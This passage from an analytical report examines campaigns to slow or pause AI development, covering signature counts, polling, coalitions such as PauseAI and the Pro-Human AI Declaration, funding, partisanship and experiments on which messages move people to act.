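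The statement's own page later showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by Ekō, which campaigns online on many issues. The latest published total, on the Institute's list of open letters, was 134,015 by June 2026. The list appears to have shown the same number before the Institute added the Pro-Human AI Declaration to it in March, so either almost nobody was still signing or the Institute had stopped updating the counter.

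The total of 134,015 signatures counts the people who heard about the statement and were willing to give their name and email address. It can't show what share of the public agrees, because people who disagree have nothing to sign. Even if all the signers lived in the United States, they would be about one in 2,000 adults, or roughly 308 people in each House district.

The number of signatures also depends on how hard organisers look for them. Ekō's *The Human Statement* reports 340,000 signers for a short version of the Pro-Human AI Declaration and aims for a million. Ekō asks each signer to pass it on to three others. If everyone asked signed and did the same, a chain started by one person would pass a million signers after 13 rounds. But if fewer than one in three sign, each round will tend to be smaller than the last and the chain will die out.

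Ekō's 340,000 signers endorse meaningful human control of powerful AI. The short version they signed doesn't mention a prohibition on superintelligence, so they can't all be counted as supporters of one. Adding them to the signers of the 2025 statement would also count some people twice. The declaration's list of organisations repeats several names, and it includes a travel website as well as the American Federation of Teachers.

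Polls measure public opinion better than signature counts do. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely US voters in February and found that 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was scientific consensus and strong public support, while 9% disagreed. The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points. However, the Institute was testing principles from a declaration it supported, and respondents tend to agree with statements put to them.

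Campaigners can also overstate poll results. In the survey that the Institute released with the Statement on Superintelligence, 5% of Americans supported the current, unregulated development of AI, and 64% wanted to hold off on superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo, including people with no opinion, as an opponent of the race.

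### Whether the letters changed anything

No major laboratory paused in 2023. Aguirre wrote a year later that, if anything, the companies had sped up. Reiner believed the letter had slowed them a little, but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have gone without it.

Aguirre also pointed to what governments did in the year after the letter. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act. But none of these measures made a company pause, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nearly two years before the letter. The letter might have influenced late changes to the act, or the timing of the order and the summit, but Aguirre offers no evidence that it did.

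The claim that the letter changed the political agenda is more plausible. Struckman and Kupiec had no doubt that it started a mainstream discussion, and several of their interviewees had signed for that reason. But the letter's effect is hard to separate from that of OpenAI's releases. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and GPT-4 came out eight days before the date on the letter. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) treats the letter as one of several controversies that followed ChatGPT. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, think ChatGPT is the simplest explanation for the rise in interest and investment, which then led to more concern about existential risk.

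Google search data cannot settle this. A rise in searches for AI risk in the spring of 2023 would include searches by people who had read about the letter and by people who had just tried GPT-4. Weekly search totals also can't separate the effects of events that came close together. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, announced that he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and the extinction statement followed at the end of the month.

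A statement's influence is easier to trace when its wording is distinctive. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. She could have given a similar warning without it, but the quotation is moderate evidence that the statement affected how one very senior politician talked about AI. It provides little evidence about whether she acted differently.

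### Whether the letters distracted from present harms

Some critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does. *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial. So did the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who wanted people to focus on known problems such as disinformation, biased data and loss of privacy.

Swoboda and colleagues break down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the damage AI is doing now. According to the argument, this happens because such talk brings more hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

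They reject most of these steps. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, but they attribute the rise to ChatGPT. They argue that executives were prominent because they were already powerful, and that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. Politicians also kept working on current problems. Biden's order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

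Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew, and that groups working on it kept their funding. This makes a large distraction unlikely but can't rule out a smaller one, because attention to present harms might have grown faster without the warnings. Claims that the letters succeeded are weak for the same reason, since we don't know what would have happened without them. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in the answer. Experiments can test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about bias, but they can't show whether the warnings change how ministers divide their time.

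The interviews with signers support both sides. Most of the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were worried about present harms and thought the pause letter would help get those harms taken seriously. But the Institute attached their names to a text that emphasized a danger many of them did not expect.

A related objection is that the letters served AI companies, though it applies differently to each text. A pause would have set OpenAI back the most because it had the best model, while its rivals could have kept training until they caught up with GPT-4. Elon Musk, one of the pause letter's best-known signers, had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the month the letter was published. A rule that looks neutral can thus favour whoever is behind, but most of the signers had no such company, so Musk's interest doesn't make the letter a commercial manoeuvre.

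The extinction statement is more open to the charge. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei gave up nothing by signing it, and they could present themselves as responsible while warning that their products might become immensely powerful. Swoboda and colleagues reply that frightening people is a risky strategy for a company that wants to avoid regulation. The executives' signatures have also helped their opponents. The organisers of #TeamHuman link to the statement when they argue for slowing the companies down.

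## How the coalitions are built and what divides them

Most groups that want to slow AI are small, so they look for partners. They agree on a minimal shared demand and keep their own positions on the rest. Suppose a nurses' union objects to software that does its members' work, a climate group objects to data centres, and a safety group fears that developers will lose control of a future model. None would endorse the others' whole programme, but all three could march for a slowdown. The union could contribute members, the climate group its experience of running protests, and the safety group its contacts with AI researchers whose warnings journalists will take seriously.

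The shared demand is usually vague, which lets politicians choose what it means. In September 2026 lawmakers were urging Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to pass AI safeguards. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) describes a planned House vote on protecting households from the energy costs of data centres as a nod to voters' worries about AI. Such a law could please people with high electricity bills without slowing AI research.

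Partners also give up some control of the message. A safety group warning that AI will soon be too powerful to control can't stop a partner from telling the same crowd that AI is useless.

### The left-right alliance

In early January 2026, about 90 people arrived at a New Orleans hotel for a conference on AI without knowing who else would be there. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to trade unionists. Pro-Trump commentators were there with people who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. The secrecy probably helped, because guests could find out whether they agreed on anything before their supporters knew they had met.

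The result was the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration. According to Hardin, the coalition wrote it over several workshops and finished it after New Orleans. Its supporters include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also lists PauseAI and ControlAI.

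These groups agree that people should stay in charge of AI and that companies should be held responsible for the harm it does. Their 33 principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels telling people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives in some cases of egregious harm. The broadest principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI, was also the most popular in the Institute's polling, with 83% of respondents agreeing. Support for prohibiting superintelligence, which would stop some development, was 14 points lower.

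The allies disagree most openly about China. On 15 September 2026 the Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, where Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other. Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to stop China from getting American chips and to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). The two approaches might be compatible if chip restrictions gave China a reason to negotiate, but neither man proposed combining them.

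The disagreement over China matters because opponents of a slowdown rely on the same issue. Johnson told CNN that the United States could not have a moratorium because China would overtake it, and Sanders and Bannon would give him incompatible replies.

The groups also differ over whether to slow AI or build it differently. On the day of the assembly, Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, cooperate with countries other than the United States and China, and design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". Someone who wants better AI products can support all of these plans and still oppose a pause.

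### PauseAI and Pull the Plug

Frieda Lurken, who helped found Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, started Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate, to decide how companies develop AI. PauseAI wants a treaty that stops frontier AI development until it is safe. On 28 February 2026 the two groups marched past AI companies' offices in London with Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies on all kinds of subjects.

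Their event included both demands. According to PauseAI (2026), the marchers called on the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, then held a gathering modelled on a citizens' assembly. In the same press release, Pull the Plug's spokesperson complained that politicians are giving AI the power to change people's lives and hurt children without asking them, but didn't mention a pause.

Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a march whose participants had a wide range of concerns. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI and spoke about corporate power. Many of the marchers were worried about water and data centres, and a group of picture-book authors and illustrators called AI "the thief of everything" on their flag. A musician suggested licensing legitimate uses of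 AI and forbidding the rest.

PauseAI has tried to guard against this kind of drift. Da Rui and Fournes want to avoid association with general anti-AI feeling because they fear the public will mistake PauseAI for a movement against technology. National chapters must follow a charter, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use its name. PauseAI also says it will refuse allies that it expects to foster violence, but its rules do not bind the people an ally brings to a march.

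The two groups' goals could also conflict. A binding citizens' assembly might vote to let frontier development continue, and PauseAI would then have to oppose the process its partner had asked for. A pause would leave today's chatbots and image generators on sale. Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that the two kinds of risk need not compete. The groups can march together on that basis, but a government with time for only one AI bill would have to choose between their demands.

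### Irreplaceable's partnership

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for the October 2026 walkout. They include the union National Nurses United, the climate groups Sunrise Movement and Climate Defenders, youth groups such as Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow, and the AI safety group Stop the AI Race. Three of the partners (Public Citizen, Evitable and the women's group UltraViolet) also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so adding up the members of different coalitions overstates how many organisations are involved.

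The groups share the demand "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable also promises "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", which roughly correspond to public control, a fair economy and safety. The walkout's web page puts warnings from people inside AI companies above complaints about lost jobs, stolen work, surveillance and the climate. One warning is from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A nurses' union lacks the expertise to make that estimate credibly, but it can join a campaign that quotes him.

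The partners have not yet agreed on what a freeze would involve, and their demands differ. Irreplaceable plans to develop a shared federal agenda in 2027, the year after the walkout. Stop the AI Race would accept a promise from the heads of all the major laboratories to stop together, but that would leave the decision with the executives, and Irreplaceable wants to take it away from them. Some signs at the San Francisco rally read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). A freeze on new models would do little for those protesters if companies kept building data centres to run existing models.

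Organising first and negotiating later makes sense for a group that launched only in August. But members who joined for different reasons may find out in 2027 that they can't agree.

### The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

The London march brought together two camps that had argued for years. People in AI ethics work mainly on harm from systems already in use, such as biased decisions and surveillance, while people in AI safety work mainly on future systems that might escape human control. Each camp has had its own coalitions. In July 2025, more than 90 organisations, including unions, consumer groups and environmental justice groups, launched a "People's AI Action Plan" against the Trump administration's AI plan, according to the AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation*. The institute lists the Algorithmic Justice League,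 which campaigns against biased AI, among the members.

Part of the dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted each premise into one of five types: current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. Then they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises that explained the disagreement.

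The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about existential risk, 37% of those about jobs and 26% of those about human relationships. Disagreements about extinction and jobs came mostly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes, while values and definitions played a larger part in disagreements about relationships. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

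This is mildly encouraging for coalitions, because new evidence can change people's forecasts more easily than their values. But Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists, a division that doesn't fit the many ethics campaigners who are pessimistic about AI companies but doubt that AI will kill everyone. Podcast guests are also an unrepresentative sample, with far more technologists than people harmed by algorithms, for example by being wrongly refused a loan.

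The rest of the dispute, which continues, is about who gets money and attention. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a world in which drones go almost unregulated while "Drone Safety Researchers" receive vast sums to worry about superintelligent dogs flying them. Ordinary aviation engineers, who know how to stop a drone hitting a passenger jet, get almost nothing. The comparison depends on loss of control being as fanciful as the dogs, which safety researchers dispute. But a funder who shares their fears still has to decide how much to spend on harms that are already happening.

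Some of the old hostility has eased. The American Federation of Teachers joined the 2025 coalition and signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. So did Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute who now heads the foundation behind the messaging service Signal. Evidence from Swoboda and colleagues makes it unlikely that talk of extinction has badly distracted people from present harms, so cooperation looks less harmful than critics feared in 2023. But the two sides still disagree about which law should come first.

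### Who pays

When da Rui and Fournes appealed for funds, PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or roughly $200,000 a year for a network in more than 15 countries. They expected the group's money to run out in October 2026. The Future of Life Institute has more than 35 full-time staff and set aside up to $8 million for a single advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", about 13 times PauseAI's total spending over three years.

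Much of the Institute's wealth came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who in 2021 gave it tokens then valued at about $665 million. The Center for AI Safety has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Groups with broader membership have other sources of money. Unions, for instance, collect dues, and *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes a $5 million super PAC backed by tech workers and unions.

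A group that relies on a few donors can lose most of its income through one decision, and it has a reason to choose work those donors like. Da Rui and Fournes also acknowledge that PauseAI could absorb money that would do more good elsewhere. They say they try to bring in donors who wouldn't otherwise have supported AI safety, but admit that it's hard to observe whether they succeed.

Some donors also have a financial interest in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. A pause could cost both of them money. The Institute has since publicly condemned Anthropic as reckless, despite Tallinn's investment.

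### Whether the movement is manufactured

Critics think this money has created the movement. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many have concluded that AI is among the greatest dangers. Wang describes a network of philanthropies, research groups, political committees and campaigners with ties to effective altruists.

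Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that more than 100 million people read within a day. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards human-level AI, argues that Coxon belonged to an organised group of believers in AI doom before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic, and that he timed his exit with the group's support. Goertzel still accepts that the fear seems heartfelt.

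Suspicion isn't confined to the right. The conservative blog post Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, mocked protests in San Francisco, while the liberal site Talking Points Memo asked *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*

There is plenty of evidence of coordination. The Future of Life Institute recruited signatories privately, invited people to a secret meeting and paid for advertisements. But unions and business groups do the same, and a well-organised campaign can still represent what people think. Showing that the movement is manufactured would require evidence that the concern would largely disappear without the donors. The New Orleans guests make that less likely, because teachers' unions and evangelical leaders had their own members and money long before they took up AI. PauseAI's budget is also not what one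 would expect of a fake mass movement.

Donors have probably had more influence over which fears about AI get heard than over whether people have them. Without donors, people would still be angry about AI's effects on jobs, children and electricity bills, but there might be fewer full-time staff explaining why superintelligence could be uncontrollable. That is a reason to check who funds a group before assuming the public shares its priorities, though the funding has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

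### Whether slowing AI becomes a partisan cause

Opinion on new issues often doesn't divide along party lines at first. In the late 1990s, just under half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. People who know little about a subject tend to follow politicians they trust and back away from ideas they associate with the other party. *Party Cues in the News* (2021), by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, found signs that Republicans became more sceptical about climate change partly in reaction to Democratic politicians' messages. Proposals to slow AI development could therefore lose support among Republican voters just because prominent Democrats back them.

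In September 2026 neither party had a common position on AI. Trump said the industry's warnings were exaggerated, and Johnson wanted companies, not Congress, to police safety. But Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies in March to work with the Future of Life Institute on protecting families from AI companions. Politicians in both parties had pushed legislation to expand AI, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams, although data centres were unpopular across the political spectrum.

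There were also signs of partisan division. Both sponsors of the bill to ban superintelligence come from the left of Congress, and one of them, Greg Casar, predicted that donors fighting AI regulation would become "toxic", Common Dreams reports. On the right, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) portrays AI safety experts as a partisan class, like the people who worked against online disinformation. Irreplaceable takes donations through ActBlue, the platform that Democratic candidates use, and none of its walkout partners is obviously conservative.

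Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI chooses its language and allies to appeal across mainstream politics. Other campaigners look to the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which began on the anti-war left and sought support beyond it. Lovely (2026) notes in *Freeze AI!* that an early freeze proposal won 59% of the vote in Massachusetts districts that Ronald Reagan carried.

Campaigns may still have to change their demand to keep Republican support. A US law that slowed American laboratories while cutting China off from their technology might keep Bannon's support, but it would be a unilateral pause, which PauseAI says it will never ask for.

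## Which messages move people to act

Each group in a coalition can give its members a different reason to slow AI, so campaigners need to know which reasons lead people to act. Polls about worry are a poor guide, because someone can be very worried about AI but rank it eleventh among the country's problems and never sign a petition or write to a legislator about it.

### Concern, salience and action

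In Britain, concern is widespread and probably growing. Euronews (2026) reported in May that only 28% of the UK public thought AI was positive for the country, compared with almost half of students. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,055 UK adults in June and found that attitudes had become more negative over three years. Generation Z used AI more regularly than others but was more likely to limit its use.

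In the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, people who ranked AI as a less important issue than war and unemployment were still worried about it, 60% of them about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The survey dates from June 2025, before the largest protests and the US midterm elections, so AI may rank higher now. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, based on a 2026 survey of 2,774 UK adults, found that voters leaving the governing Labour Party were the most worried about AI. But these voters may be unhappy with the government about many things, and Diffusion.Au accepts that AI is only part of the reason they are leaving.

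Petitions offer a rough measure of action, but signature totals depend too much on publicity to show which message works best. Pownall's *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres* (2026), which is about environmental damage, had 28,882 signatures about a month after it opened on the UK Parliament's website. PauseAI Global's *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* (2026) had 1,000 signatures a few days before the summit in India that it was meant to influence. The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, which is also about safety, has 134,015.

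### How wording changes support for slowing AI

In its February 2026 poll of US voters, the Future of Life Institute asked respondents to choose between two visions of AI. One had humans in charge, protection for children, strong privacy rights and companies held accountable for the harm they do. The other had fast progress, few rules and markets deciding what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%, and even Trump voters preferred it by 73% to 14%.

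A voter who cared only about children's safety would have had to choose the first vision, whatever she thought about the speed of development. The margins shrank when the Institute asked about narrower subjects. For example, respondents favored preventing AI monopolies by 69% to 16%. The question closest to the campaigners' demands was about prohibiting superintelligence. On that question, 69% agreed and 22% neither agreed nor disagreed. To disagree, respondents had to reject a safety condition that sounds reasonable, and the question mentioned no drawbacks.

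Some polls do mention a tradeoff. In October 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology entrepreneur. Supporting rules that might slow AI is a weaker position than supporting a deliberate slowdown.

In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities described a pause in AI development in fairly neutral terms and found 51% of Americans in favour and 25% against. The polling company YouGov, using other wordings that year, found between 58% and 61% in favour. Wording may have moved support by up to 10 points, but supporters outnumbered opponents every time.

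The choice of respondents can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) collects responses to the wording of the 2023 extinction statement. Agreement was 70% among US voters in 2023, about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 93% among people who came to a Harvard talk about extinction in 2026, measured before the talk began.

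### Whether fear of losing control has fallen

Trippenbach and colleagues report that the share of people worried about losing control of AI is holding steady at around 60%, but *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. It attributes the figures to the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries.

Both claims rely at least partly on the Seismic Foundation's work. Trippenbach works there, and the paper cites the foundation's survey as one of its sources for the steady 60%. That survey was done only once, in June 2025, so it can't measure a change over two years. The 67% presumably came from an earlier poll, which may have used a different question or covered different countries. For instance, more people will say yes to "are you worried that people could lose control of AI?" than to "do you expect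 people to lose control of AI?"

The fall is therefore weak evidence that people have become less afraid. To settle the matter, researchers would need to ask similar samples the same question in both years. Devlin and colleagues found that attitudes toward AI had become more negative, which makes a collapse in worry less likely, though people can dislike AI more while fearing a takeover less.

### Experiments on willingness to act

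The most direct evidence comes from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements. In a preregistered trial reported in March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. Environmental harm scored highest on an index of willingness to act, at 100, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

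In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support, the Lab planned to use eight groups and measure both what people said they intended to do and tangible actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. The index seems to be relative. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab gave the strongest harm that score and scaled the rest against it. Environmental harm and extinction would score 100 and 14 if they had raised willingness to act by 10 points and 1.4 points, but also if they had raised it by only 1 point and 0.14 points. The index therefore ranks the messages but gives little indication of how much any of them achieved.

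The share who signed the petition is easier to interpret, but it covers everyone in the trial, including some who would have signed without reading anything. If the Lab kept its eight groups, each had about 430 people, and the difference in signing between any two groups would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The trial would probably not have detected a gap of 3 or 4 points between the extinction and jobs messages, though a gap of that size could matter a great deal to a campaign.

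The Lab's research also shows that concern and action can diverge. The environment came top of the action index, but Transformer reports the Lab's finding that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) inferred from that finding that AI warfare was the most likely cause of protest, though warfare did not top the action index.

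Trippenbach and colleagues instead used a forced-choice test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked which would make people most likely to act, for instance by contacting a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Forced choices stop people from rating everything highly, but some message has to come last even if all 18 would work. Respondents did not have to take any action in this test, either.

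| Harm | Social Change Lab's action index | Rank in the forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 | Not tested |
| Job losses | 58 | Highest |
| Damage to relationships | 38 | Not tested |
| Harm to children | Not tested | Among the highest |
| Human extinction | 14 | Lowest |

The two studies agree about extinction, although the forced choice has some exceptions, such as people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes. The studies agree less about jobs, which easily won the forced choice but got a middling score in Britain. Focus groups may explain the difference. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they didn't see jobs as a political problem.

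Each theme has three messages, so one badly written message can also drag down the theme's average. A single message sharply lowered the average for mental health. In it, somebody says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Extinction might score higher with different messages.

### Experiments on belief and concern

Other experiments test whether a message changes what people think. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the bigger concern.

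This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes the public care less about bias or fraud. The survey showed people only a few headlines, which is much less exposure than years of coverage, but the result is still useful to a coalition because a safety group can talk about extinction without obviously undermining its partners.

In another experiment, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk such as facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Both versions raised concern, but the one about a victim raised it more, and participants found it more vivid. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only one set in a hypothetical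 future, so a story can be compelling even if the harm it describes hasn't happened. The experiment didn't test whether readers would act.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at their own event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered surveys both before and after. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

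That jump overstates the change, because respondents chose among seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose by only 6 points, from about 51% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The effect was greatest among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject: nine raised their answer and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered it.

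These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, and there was no comparison group. Some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, though the survey was anonymous. *Effective AI Outreach*, an online post by a campaigner, describes a pilot with a similar weakness. After people had spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more in favour of federal regulation, but asking people whether something has just changed their minds encourages them to say yes.

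### Persuading people and getting them to act

A message that changes minds may do little to get people to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants talked to an AI model that either tried to get them to sign or discussed something neutral. A signature counted only if the participant went to another website and entered their name and email address.

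The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions that most increased support for a petition did not get the most signatures. In the second experiment, a model instructed to supply facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight versions. Helping people plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and mixing all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

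Attitudes changed most among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose most among existing supporters. Many people already say they are worried about AI. If the same pattern holds for them, a campaign that wants signatures may gain more by giving them something specific to do than by explaining the danger again.

This evidence is limited because none of the petitions was about AI risk, the researchers paid people to take part, and signing is easy. Effects on attitudes and signing appeared unrelated, but the researchers compared just 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, which may have been too few to detect a moderate relationship.

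### Why extinction messages may fall flat

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons why some messages did better than others. They support each with research on other subjects. In their own test they compared messages but did not test these explanations.

One reason warnings of AI catastrophe might not move people to act is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to what they already believe, so they dismiss the warning. The theory is in some doubt, since *Many Labs 4* (2022), a collaboration of more than a dozen laboratories, failed to reproduce one of its classic results. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also became more worried after reading about catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to dismiss such warnings. People might still accept the warning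 and not act on it, but nobody has shown that this happens with AI.

AI warnings may also seem unbelievable because people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, and most people guess far too low. Psychologists have demonstrated this bias many times. Its effect on AI warnings is conjecture, but researchers could easily test it by explaining exponential growth to half of a warning's readers and seeing whether the warning worked better on them.

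The third explanation is that people remember and respond to things they can relate to their own lives. A parent can more easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot than a machine taking over the world. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. That fits their explanation, but a simpler one is that searches rose because a death and a lawsuit against a famous company are big news.

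Vividness has better support, because researchers measured it in the experiment with victims' stories and found that it explained the extra concern. However, they varied it only indirectly, by randomly assigning the stories. If this explanation is right, campaigners could keep warning about catastrophe but make their warnings more vivid.

Climate activism is evidence that distant, abstract dangers can mobilise people. Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes how Greta Thunberg's solitary protest in 2018 grew into school strikes by millions of students. It also notes that the strikes followed decades of organising and warnings from scientists, whereas mass campaigning about AI began in 2023.

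### The case for talking about extinction

The experiments measure how average members of the public respond to messages, but a campaign may not need to persuade them. Warnings about extinction have persuaded influential people who are too few to noticeably change the results of a national survey. They include the scientists and executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement and more than a hundred British parliamentarians whom ControlAI briefed.

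The message that gets the most signatures may not recruit the most activists. Suppose that, out of 10,000 people, a message about jobs gets 2,000 to sign a petition and five to volunteer every week, while a message about extinction gets 500 to sign and 20 to volunteer. The jobs message would win any experiment that counted signatures, but a small organisation might prefer the extinction message. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act. They think such people are unusual, which may be true, but unusual people can still build a movement.

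The other argument is that people mobilised by anger about water or electricity bills can get what they want without any slowdown in AI research. According to the Contentious Politics of AI Network, Anthropic pledged early in 2026 to cover the extra energy costs its data centres create, and most of the large technology companies followed. A company could likewise protect children from chatbots without slowing the training of its next model.

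*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that narrow complaints can lead to broad laws. After the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful posts on Instagram, public anger moved from the posts to the design of the platform. The Online Safety Act that followed covered far more than the original complaint and has kept growing. The essay acknowledges that nobody has shown the same would happen with frontier AI. The Act also regulates services people already use. It never stopped anyone from building a more powerful social network, and a restriction of that kind would be closer to what PauseAI wants.

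Campaigners can use both messages with different audiences, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that this would do little to reduce concern about present dangers. A group takes a risk if it recruits people on one issue and then asks them to campaign on another that they don't believe in.

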